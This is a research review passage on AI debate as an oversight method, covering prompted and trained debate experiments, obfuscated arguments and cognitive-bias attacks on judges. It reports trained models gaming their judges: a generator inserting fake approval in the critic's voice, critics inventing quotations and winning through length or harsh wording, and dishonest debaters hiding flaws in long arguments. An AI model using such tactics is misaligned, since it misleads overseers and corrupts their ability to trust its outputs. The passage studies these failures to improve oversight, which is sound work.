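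But a judge that ignored the debate would do about as well as it did alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse, so something in the transcript must have misled it. The larger Qwen judge also seems to have relied too much on the debate, since it followed its critic into many errors.

Hiding a document forces the judge to depend on the debaters, which removes the first of these problems but may not remove the second. A judge in a hidden-story debate can also trust the wrong debater, though the verified quotes limit how far that debater can mislead it.

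### Weak arguments for wrong answers

Models that companies have trained to be honest often defend falsehoods badly, as Khan and colleagues found in debates that didn't use the hidden stories. Researchers at New York University had the same problem when they asked people with no programming experience to judge debates about what a piece of code would output. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, they dropped the project after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus could not argue well enough for wrong answers to easy questions.

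Bad lying can't explain why debate failed to beat direct answering, because it makes the judge's task easier and should raise the score for debate. Khan and colleagues point out that if the dishonest debater always concedes, the judge will be right every time, but the experiment will provide no evidence about oversight.

Weak lying can explain debate's small lead over consultancy, because judges don't need an opponent's help to catch a consultant who defends a wrong answer badly. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that honesty training may have handicapped their dishonest debaters. If so, the disappointing results are more worrying, because their judges might have done even worse against more skilful liars.

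In the code and puzzle experiments with a critic, no model had to argue for an answer it thought was wrong. The success of those experiments therefore doesn't depend on models being bad at lying, but they also don't test whether a judge can cope with a skilled liar.

### What counts as the judge working alone?

How useful debate looks depends on what it is compared with. Kenton and colleagues found that on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate beat assigned consultancy but had little advantage over having the judge answer directly. When the consultant and one of the debaters could choose which answer to defend, judges' overall accuracy on those tasks was about the same in both formats. Judges in debate rejected more of the wrong choices but also more of the right ones.

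The critic experiments raise a similar problem, because open consultancy includes the proposer's explanation of its own solution, which can make a judge too willing to approve it. The researchers therefore also tested judges who saw the solution with no further argument. The table gives Elasky and colleagues' macro-F1 scores for all eight combinations of models and subjects. The last column shows how much debate changed ordinary accuracy compared with consultancy.

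| Task and models (debaters / judge) | Solution only | Open consultancy | Debate | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 | +10.8 |
| Puzzles: Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 | +10.9 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 | +7.6 |
| Code: gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | +1.3 (not significant) |
| Code: Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | +0.6 (not significant) |
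| Mathematics: Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 | +2.5 |
| Mathematics: gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | +5.0 |
| Mathematics: Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 | +1.5 (not significant) |

Debate beat both consultancy and seeing the solution alone by a wide margin on the puzzles and in the larger Qwen pair's coding debates. The mathematics results were much weaker. With debate, the larger Qwen judge gained about 15 points over consultancy but only five over seeing the solution alone. The gpt-oss judge gained six points over consultancy and nothing over the solution alone. Much of the apparent benefit of debate in mathematics therefore came from undoing the harm done by the proposer's explanations.

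Debate can also score higher than consultancy on macro-F1 without making judges any better at telling which solutions are correct. If half of all solutions are correct, a judge who approves half of them at random scores 0.50, while one who approves 90% at random scores about 0.40. Since consultancy tends to make judges agree with the consultant, a reader asked whether debate had scored higher only because its verdicts were more evenly balanced.

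To check how much of the gain came from more balanced verdicts, Elasky and colleagues calculated the macro-F1 that random verdicts would have scored at the approval rates they observed. For the larger Qwen pair on code, random verdicts would have scored 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, so balance explains about one point of the 14-point gain. Ordinary accuracy changed in the same direction as macro-F1, though mostly by less.

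#### Faulty answer keys

A debate can also appear to fail because the official answers are wrong. The group's earlier negative results included BigCodeBench, a set of coding tasks. In one task, the instructions said to include both the first and last dates, so a list covering 1 to 10 January should have had ten entries, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote code that produced ten and the judge approved it, so the judge was marked wrong.

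After a debate, judges approved 90% of the solutions marked as wrong on the original BigCodeBench tasks, compared with 30% when they saw only a solution. The researchers later attributed the difference to faulty instructions and tests. Their automated review of all 1,140 tasks found possible problems in 57%.

The hidden-story experiments had avoided this problem by using questions carefully filtered for agreed answers. Better questions may therefore explain part of the difference between hidden stories and other tasks. When the group later switched to cleaner tasks, the models and the format also changed, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed to the group's better results.

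### What the missing document explains

The strongest evidence that the hidden document matters comes from experiments that changed the evidence while keeping much else the same. In the first study by Parrish and colleagues, extracts from the story helped judges, but arguments did not. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, the same debaters and judges did much better, relative to direct answering, when the debaters had a document that the judge lacked. The document also gave the debaters more knowledge and the judge more to learn, so this comparison doesn't isolate a single cause.

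Khan and colleagues' early failures are much weaker evidence. Their debaters either knew no more than the judge or faced a judge that was bad at weighing arguments, and either problem could have made debate fail on any subject. Debate's lead over assigned consultancy appeared on tasks with and without a document, so it is no evidence that the document made the difference.

A critic can help if it knows better than the judge which answers are right. The results with a critic show that this advantage doesn't have to come from a hidden document. In the story debates, both experts could read the text that settled the question. On the ARC puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better than its judge at solving them.

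However, the successful critics also had something for the judge to check. On a coding problem, a critic could name an input that would make the program give the wrong output. On an ARC puzzle, it could point to a grid that didn't fit the proposer's rule. The judge could check either claim without a document. These results are evidence against the idea that debate needs a privileged source, but they don't show that it can work without a short, checkable claim. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* leaves open whether a critic would help with research plans or other work that a program can't grade.

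GPQA could help separate the two remaining explanations. An experimenter could keep only the questions that the debaters answer reliably without the expert's explanation and that a weaker judge usually gets wrong. The debaters would then know the answers but have no text to quote. If debate helped the judge as much as it does when the explanation is available, the benefit would come from the debaters' knowledge. If debate no longer helped, the quotations would be the more likely source of the original benefit.

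## Does honesty keep its advantage when debaters are trained without a source?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers told existing models to debate and measured how often the judge was right. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train models. After each debate, training makes the winner's kind of argument more likely next time. Nobody tells the model which tactics to learn, so over many thousands of debates it should become more honest if honest arguments win more often, or learn a trick if the trick wins more often.

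### Why prompting cannot settle the dispute

Khan and colleagues warn that debate may not work with deceptive models, since they tested only models that training had inclined to be honest. When they made consultants more persuasive by choosing among drafts, the consultants defending wrong answers improved the most. They suggest that this selection let the models "explore deceptive approaches" they did not normally use.

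*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models persuade best when they defend positions they already hold, and treats this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the same models could produce more elaborate and higher-quality arguments for positions they did not hold. They may be less persuasive when defending those positions because the truth is easier to defend, or only because companies trained them into habits that further training could remove.

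Choosing the best of several drafts is a weak substitute for training, because it can only find tactics the model already uses occasionally. If a deceptive tactic appears in one draft in 100,000, a debater that picks from 16 drafts will find it about once in 6,000 turns. Reinforcement learning can reach the same tactic gradually. Rewarding a slightly misleading argument makes the model more likely to produce a more misleading one, which is then rewarded too.

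*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training for safety. It assumes that training has roughly reached an equilibrium, where neither side could gain much by changing its strategy, and that the model did not deliberately underperform during training. Prompted debates give little evidence about the first assumption, because the debaters have not been trained to find their best strategies.

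### Early training on hidden stories

The first attempts to train debaters kept the hidden story and the quote checker. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan describes training versions of Anthropic's Claude 2 on 1,586 two-option questions from QuALITY. Each debater wrote one speech without seeing the other's. The reward was the gap between the judge's scores for the two answers, positive for the winner and negative for the loser.

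On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no debate stayed at about 67%. But Radhakrishnan was also training the judge on the right answers, so the improvement may have come from that training. Stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. A large difference in skill between the two debaters lowered its accuracy considerably, so arguing for the right answer did not always make up for being the weaker debater.

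Arnesen and colleagues kept the judge fixed, which makes their gain of four percentage points easier to attribute to the debaters. They had Llama 3 8B, a small open model, write pairs of speeches for the same side of a debate. They then trained the model to favour the speech that left the judge more confident in that side, whether or not that side was correct.

They also tested whether their models had learned arguments that would persuade other judges, by comparing the win rates of successive versions under the original judge and under GPT-4o, which was not used in training. The two sets of win rates had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had become better at persuading the judge they were trained with, but the judge's accuracy had not improved. This is a sign of judge hacking, in which a model wins by exploiting the judge's systematic errors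 instead of by being right.

Facing an opponent seemed to discourage debaters from using such tricks, but they could still quote from a story, and they learned to quote much more of it. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that a judge who can't see the text may be a poor stand-in for one who reasons less well.

### Training on mathematics with nothing hidden

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported training debaters on competition mathematics with no document to quote. Nobody could use a calculator, a search engine or a program. The judge saw the full problem and solution, so any advantage the debaters had came from ability.

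The same model solved each problem as the generator, showing its working, and then argued against the solution as the critic. It could reason privately before writing in either role. The model belonged to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and solved about two thirds of the problems by itself. The debating model began slightly below that level but soon passed it.

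The judge voted eight times on whether the generator's final answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The generator produced its own answer, so it never had to defend one it would otherwise reject as wrong.

Kenton and colleagues compared this with two simpler kinds of training. In one, the judge assessed the solution without a critic. In the other, a program compared the final answer with the true one, which shows roughly how well the model could do with perfect feedback. For the other two methods, they used the true answers only to measure the results, not to set the rewards.

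| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% | Accuracy roughly holds |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Taking the judge alone as the baseline and the true answers as the ceiling, the performance gap recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

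This figure measures how often the trained generator solves a problem on its own. It should not be compared with the 62% from the hidden stories, which measured how often a judge picked the right answer after reading a debate.

The 45% also comes from a small difference between uncertain numbers. There were three runs with the judge alone, four with debate and only one with true answers. If the ceiling set by true answers were actually one point higher, debate would have recovered about 37% of the gap, and if it were one point lower, about 57%. The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was higher than the judge's alone, but they admit that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

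They consider what happened after the peak more important. On a task without an answer key, a developer cannot see when accuracy starts to fall and so cannot tell when to stop training.

### How the judge's reliability held up

To follow the judge's performance, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Let *TP* be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, *FN* the correct ones it rejects, *TN* the incorrect ones it rejects and *FP* the incorrect ones it accepts. Then

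coefficient = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

The generator's reward and the judge's reliability can move in opposite directions. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70 of 100 solutions are correct throughout.

| | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 65 of 70 | 65 of 70 |
| Incorrect solutions accepted | 10 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
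| Average reward for the generator | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Judge's coefficient | 0.63 | 0.34 |

The generator's reward has risen although it solves no more problems than before. It has only become better at getting wrong answers accepted.

Something similar happened when the judge worked alone. The reward kept rising while the coefficient steadily fell. The generator learned to write comments praising its own work in the voice of the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60%, almost all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

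In one problem, a boss leaves nine numbered letters on a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever is on top. The secretary types letter 8 before lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The generator assumed that letter 9 would always be the first typed after lunch, although the secretary might have typed it already or it might arrive later. It added remarks such as "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws", using the name that its instructions gave the critic. The judge accepted the wrong answer, 128.

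With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and the generator did not develop this habit of impersonation. It still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge kept working through solutions step by step.

In one debate, the critic helped the judge without quoting any outside text. The task was to find the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers. The generator reduced this to a cubic equation that needed three positive roots, found a boundary value and calculated its answer from that value. The critic, limited to 100 words, replied that the equation has only one real root at this value, so the three numbers cannot exist. The judge worked through the algebra, confirmed the objection and rejected the solution.

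A false objection could also fail. In another debate, the generator correctly found both solutions to a problem about logarithms, and the critic accused it of handling the case of a zero term inconsistently. The judge checked the case, found no error and accepted the solution. In both debates, the judge needed only the problem, the solution and ordinary mathematics.

#### Making the judge weaker

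The researchers then stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The judge became less reliable in every format, but adding a critic helped, and letting the generator reply to the critic helped more. With that reply, the generator came close to the accuracy it had reached with the stronger judge and a single critique. The hidden-story experiments mostly showed no such benefit from replies.

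However, the critics invented quotations from the generator's solution or falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem, and the weakened judge often believed them even though it could read both the solution and the problem. A program that compared the critics' quotations with the solution would have caught the invented ones. This check needs no privileged source, because the solution is already in the debate.

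### Why the critic needed a word limit

Debate did not work in this experiment until Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critiques kept getting longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to favour long arguments, and the critic had learned to exploit this. The researchers then penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and training was stable at all three limits.

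They think debate training with current models leads to judge hacking by default unless some rule constrains the players. A word limit is a crude rule, since it also prevents an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake at length. With a 150-word limit, the critic was already using bold type and emphatic language and could occasionally dominate a debate, though the generator's accuracy remained steady.

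The critic's behaviour is also direct evidence that training can override a prompt. The critic was prompted either to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest evidence against every solution. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and it ended up behaving the same way under both prompts. It received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was correct.

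Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, because they intend to keep only the generator's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of guilt, and say its lying would not mean the method had failed. Giving the right answer remained a good strategy for the generator, but admitting that an answer was right was a losing strategy for the critic.

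In a further test, the researchers instructed the generator to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. At first it did, though it sometimes revealed the deception by remarking that it was supposed to be wrong. During training, its accuracy rose to about the same peak as before, with or without a critic. The researchers suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than following the instruction. But they call this a mild test, because a model that follows a deceptive prompt differs from one that has learned deception in training.

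Telling the truth did not make the critic persuasive either. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the true answers to reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model learned to classify solutions quite well when trained only to do that. The judge's verdicts may have been too erratic for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change.

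It is also unclear how much it helps to train the critic. Kenton and colleagues found that fixed critics did no better than having no critic, and concluded that the two sides must train together. They also cite Gould and colleagues, who imitated training by selecting the best of many drafts and found that adding a critic raised accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. This does not contradict the training result, because selection cannot find rare tactics and the tasks and models also differed.

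### A rule against outside evidence

Without a quote checker, a generator could try to win by citing a theorem that doesn't exist. Kenton and colleagues warn their judge about this in its instructions. A solution may use standard facts from an undergraduate mathematics degree without proof. But the judge must mark a solution incorrect if it relies on an advanced theorem, a published paper or a known competition solution without proving the result in full. The judge decides what counts as advanced.

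The quote checker in the story experiments allowed outside evidence and verified it, while this rule excludes outside evidence unless the debater can prove it within the written argument. Both make it harder to win with an invented source, so the judge in the mathematics experiment did not have to take debaters' word for things even though the document was gone. The rule is practical here because competition problems are written to be solved from the problem statement and modest general knowledge.

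### A similar experiment in which the critic hacked the judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to propose and criticise solutions to the harder problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition mathematics problems. A weaker model acted as judge, and there was no hidden information. The proposer's accuracy rose during training and ended between the results for a judge without a critic and the results for true answers. But the judge's verdicts became much worse, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

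The critic had learned to call solutions incomplete or inadequate in harsh, emotional language, whatever their quality. In a longer, four-turn version, it sometimes agreed with the proposer in its first reply and then condemned the solution in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer.

Accuracy can rise even under a judge that rejects most correct solutions, because training compares several attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones, correct solutions still receive four times as much reward on average, so training favors correct answers. A more accurate proposer therefore doesn't prove that the debates have become more honest.

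Kenton and colleagues think the difference between the two experiments comes from the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the MATH questions and recognise most mistakes in them, so it had little left to learn except how to persuade. Kenton and colleagues believe this is also why the model had to be weakened by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. They used harder problems, which left their model room to improve at both solving and criticising. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that choosing a suitable task is difficult in general, because debate is unnecessary if the task is too easy and training has nothing to build on if it is too hard.

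This explanation is plausible but untested, since the experiments also used different models, training methods and formats. Wells and colleagues put more weight on the game's rules, which always reward the critic for a rejection and give it the last word. Kenton and colleagues' main format had both features, and their critic also overwhelmed the judge until they limited how much it could write. Harder problems alone were evidently not enough to prevent judge hacking. A later paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, still describes judge hacking as an open challenge.

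Each result comes from a single study of competition mathematics, and Wells and colleagues based their main comparison on a single random starting point. Still, both are evidence against the claim that honesty wins only when the judge can check quotations from a hidden text. In both experiments, training with a critic gave the model an incentive to solve problems correctly, even though no participant had a privileged source. The results also add to the prompted experiments, where debate often gave little help to a judge with full access. In Elasky and colleagues' prompted experiments, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

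### Evidence inside the argument

Mathematics still shares two of the features that people object to in the story experiments. Every problem has an agreed answer, and the judge has access to a lot of conclusive evidence. A written solution is complete, much like a short story, because every step that supports the answer should be on the page. The judge can redo the calculation if the critic names a faulty step, and has some reason to think there isn't one if the critic can't.

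The judge's task was harder in one respect, because it had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a faulty argument can still reach a true conclusion. Kenton and colleagues note that a judge who finds a flaw in the working might therefore have to solve the problem itself, which loses some of the benefit debate should bring. A judge asked only whether the reasoning was sound might have benefited more from the debate.

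A policy argument contains much less of the evidence needed to check it. In the road charge example, suppose the generator predicts that traffic will fall by 15%, and the critic replies that similar charges elsewhere cut it by only 5%. The judge cannot derive either figure from the question. Under the rule for mathematics, it would have to disregard both, leaving the debaters with almost nothing to argue about. If it accepted figures without checking them, training would reward whichever debater invented the more convincing ones. To use the figures safely, the judge would need a way to check where they came from, which would again require something like the quote checker.

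Kenton and colleagues propose studying subjective and open-ended tasks next, and suggest measuring progress against a stronger model's verdicts instead of true answers. Training could then proceed without known correct answers, but the measurements would be only as reliable as the stronger model's ability to recognise persuasive falsehoods.

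## Can human judges find the truth when no agreed source exists?

In the mathematics debates, a judge who doubted a step could redo the calculation. A judge of a research or policy dispute often has no such check, and may have no text that both sides accept as settling the matter. The experiments closest to this situation give debate modest support. People who read debates about unfamiliar technologies became more accurate, but their final accuracy was not far above 50%. In other experiments, debaters gained an advantage from arguments too long for anyone to check, or from the way they wrote.

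### Physics debates with nothing to quote

In 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates between people without software to certify evidence. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* (2020) that they also tried hiding a text from the judge, who saw only limited quotes from it. They chose physics instead, partly because it uses concepts that judges find unfamiliar and confusing, which they thought debate had to be able to handle.

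The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful understanding but little mathematics. One problem is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. In the early, free-form debates, even intelligent and motivated judges who spent about an hour were unreliable.

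Dishonest debaters often got away with being vague. In a debate about a melting iceberg, one argued that the iceberg's "displacement" increases when the trapped air escapes, so water spills over. If "the iceberg" includes the air, its displacement doesn't change. If it means only the remaining ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which part of the argument the opponent challenged.

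The team responded with cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which doesn't know what has been argued since, and then quote the reply to the judge. This gives the debate a small record of what each side has already said, which both must accept. Judges can use it to find contradictions, but not to confirm that a consistent account is true.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

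Cross-examination did not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe in detail. They give a recipe from formal logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim, F. The debater picks another statement, A, which seems as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these must be false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first is false. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which one to attack.

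The debater then defends each assertion in the same way, using a new statement for each. That makes four assertions, and after ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024, still with only one false. In the team's format, each round of debate focuses on one disputed part of the previous round. An opponent who has to guess which half contains the flaw at every split has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. Otherwise, the debate ends at a true statement and the dishonest side wins.

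Barnes ran into a messier version of the problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise it would be possible to build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so its water went further, citing Bernoulli's principle that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

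A judge can't reject every long argument, because honest arguments can be long too. When Barnes and Christiano began writing out honest arguments for two of their questions, each had about 30 parts before it was half finished. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 30 independent steps, the judge can be only about 74% sure that all of them are right (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). The dishonest debater can then say that the honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere, just as the honest debater would say about a dishonest argument.

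Barnes and Christiano found that they could build obfuscated arguments that were hard to distinguish from sound ones for all the physics questions they studied. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so their work shows that such arguments can be built but not how often they would succeed. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, a later theoretical design lets an honest debater win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one, but only under an assumption about the argument's stability.

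Michael and colleagues saw little of this problem in their story debates, but those debates differed from the physics debates in more than the quotes. Their judges could question the debaters, who wrote freely instead of following a fixed structure. The physics team was also looking for tricky questions and dishonest strategies that would break the method, while Michael and colleagues were testing whether debate helped on a realistic task. Nobody has rerun the physics debates with a certified textbook.

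A reader of *Debate update* suggested a remedy that needs no outside source. Each debater would write out a full argument beforehand, and the opponent could quote any unsupported passage from it. Barnes agreed that this works, but only if the argument is short enough to write down. However, Barnes and Christiano think experts can often be justifiably 90% sure of an answer without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

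### Ten technologies and no document

Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues ran a more recent test, published in October 2026 as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They analysed 507 judgements by people recruited online. The ten topics included mirror life, supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion, quantum computers and pictures of black holes.

For each topic, the researchers wrote a true general statement and a false one, such as that people have or haven't built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then wrote ten pairs of specific statements that fit the general ones. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back the existing market. The false one is that it paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable. About half of the judges began with the true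 general belief and half with the false one.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two specific statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. They had no document to quote, and no tool checked what they wrote. The judge chose a statement and rated their confidence before reading the debate and again afterwards. The comparison condition was assigned consultancy with the same model.

| What the judges did | Right before | Right after | *p*-value |
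|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 (compared with guessing) |
| Read a debate before discussing it in a group | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Read a debate before discussing it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

The main result is the rise from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy made judges more confident without making them more accurate. These results support debate in a setting where a liar could invent facts. Critics of the hidden-story experiments had feared that this would leave the judge helpless.

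The evidence is weaker than the *p*-value suggests. The percentages correspond to 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. With so few judges, 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so it isn't clearly better than guessing. The group also happened to start well below 50%. If the debates had only prompted judges to guess again, accuracy would have risen towards 50%, which would account for about half of the increase. After the session, the debate group was nine points ahead of the consultancy group, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

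The other rows make chance a less likely explanation. Accuracy rose after the debate in all four groups that read one, although only one increase was statistically significant. The third group answered one question before the debate and a different one after it. For example, a judge who had read about the 1970s ban might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. That group's 58.4% accuracy suggests that some judges had learned something about the topic, but chance could explain this result too.

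An overseer could improve on these figures by acting only on confident verdicts. Of the judges who read a debate on their question, either alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% answered correctly. Accuracy was 75% among those who rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100, but they made up only 27.6% of these judges. When several judges' votes were combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

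#### Model judges

Debate had no consistent effect on the AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested. GPT-5.2 improved, and Claude Sonnet 4 may have got worse. Among the other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at about 91%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Most of the larger models already knew many of the answers, so the researchers also instructed judges to hold either the true or the false general belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy then rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy barely changed overall, but debate seemed to strengthen whichever belief it held. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. The instructions told judges both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons, so these results may partly reflect how each model resolved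 that conflict.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to change an existing belief. This would explain why model judges did so well with hidden stories, where there was no existing belief to change.

#### Why 57.6% can't be compared with 88%

Khan and colleagues' human judges were right in 88% of debates with certified quotes. The 30-point difference from 57.6% does not measure what the quotes contributed, because almost everything else differed too.

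| | Hidden stories (Khan and colleagues) | Technologies (Carro and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a debate | 60%, from a separate test | 41.3%, from the same judges |
| Judges' earlier beliefs | Almost none | True for about half, false for the rest |
| Experience | 21 judges made 953 judgements | Each judge saw one debate |
| Debaters | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 drafts | Claude Opus 4.5, no such selection |
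| Words per turn | Up to 150 | Up to 100 |
| Check on the answer key | Several readers had to agree | No outside experts |

The performance gap recovered adjusts for different starting points. If a perfectly informed judge would have scored 100% on the technology questions, debate closed (57.6 − 41.3) / (100 − 41.3), or about 28% of the gap. For the story questions, the figure is 70% if the ceiling is 100%, or 97% if the ceiling is the 89% that readers of the dataset achieved. Debate still closed far more of the gap on the story questions, but that could be because those judges had more practice or no false beliefs to overcome, as well as because they had quotes.

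The highest score a judge could reach on the technology questions is also unknown. One general statement that counts as true is that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs". Its truth depends on what counts as an organ, so a well-informed judge could disagree and be marked wrong. Carro and colleagues list among their limitations the lack of expert checking and the simplicity of the task, which depended on unfamiliar facts rather than long chains of reasoning.

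### Claims about COVID-19 and climate change

People had little reason to care whether mirror molecules exist, but many already had strong views on COVID-19 and climate change, the subjects chosen for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). The study compared judges who held mainstream beliefs with judges who were sceptical of them.

Two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false. In each of three rounds, both debaters spoke, and the judge could then question either one or point out a problem. Judges rated the claim and their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after the debate, and wrote a justification at the end. The experiment again compared debate with assigned consultancy.

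Debate did better than consultancy. According to Carro and colleagues, the human judges' accuracy improved less than in Carro and colleagues' own study, though these judges also started with higher accuracy and so had less room to improve. Model judges with human-like personas did better than both the human judges and models without a persona.

In these debates, the researchers gave the models relevant reference sources and had them cite these in their arguments. This setup is closer to a real policy dispute than a debate about a hidden story is, because each side can point to documents and no single document settles the question. The results support using debate on contested subjects, but they don't show how well people would judge if neither side had anything to cite.

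The claims were also controversial only in that some members of the public disputed the answers. Carro and colleagues note that Rahman and colleagues required claims that reliable sources could verify. Judges had to reach the conclusion those sources supported, and it would be harder to judge a dispute in which the best sources disagree.

### Rhetorical tricks in detective debates

If judges can't check the facts, they may rely more on how an argument sounds. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with four detective stories, each with a known culprit. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The debaters were told not to invent facts, but the judge had not read the story and saw no certified quotes.

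The researchers wrote one ordinary debate for each story. They then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four techniques:

- anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to give too much weight to what they hear first;
- verbosity, or greater length;
- logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two options;
- jargon that adds nothing to the argument.

They applied each technique to each side in turn and made two versions of each resulting debate, which gave 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. Each of 369 people judged one debate and received a 50-cent bonus if they named the culprit.

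To estimate the effect, Liu and colleagues let *X* be 1 if side A used a technique, −1 if side B did, and 0 if neither did. They fitted

log-odds of choosing A = α + β*X*

and defined the shift towards the side using the technique as

shift = ½[σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)]

where σ turns log-odds into a probability. The shift was 8.6 percentage points (*p* = 0.002), with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. In an otherwise even debate, a side would therefore win about 59% of votes when it used a technique and 41% when its opponent did. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone.

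The techniques helped whichever side used them, so they made the verdict depend less on the truth. A quote checker would do little against them. Michael and colleagues blamed rhetoric and style for only 8% of the wrong verdicts in their human debates, or about two debates, but nobody had instructed those debaters to use such techniques.

Liu and colleagues' figure may overstate the danger because the judges saw only techniques that had already worked on an AI model. Before the experiment, the researchers tested every altered debate on six models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. But training a debater to win would select techniques in a similar way, and trained critics in the mathematics experiments did learn to use emphatic or harsh language.

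Judges who correctly identified which side had used a technique chose that side less often than the other judges did (48% versus 63%). Warning people about rhetoric might therefore help. But judges answered the question about bias after giving their verdicts, and people may be quicker to call an argument biased if they have already rejected it.

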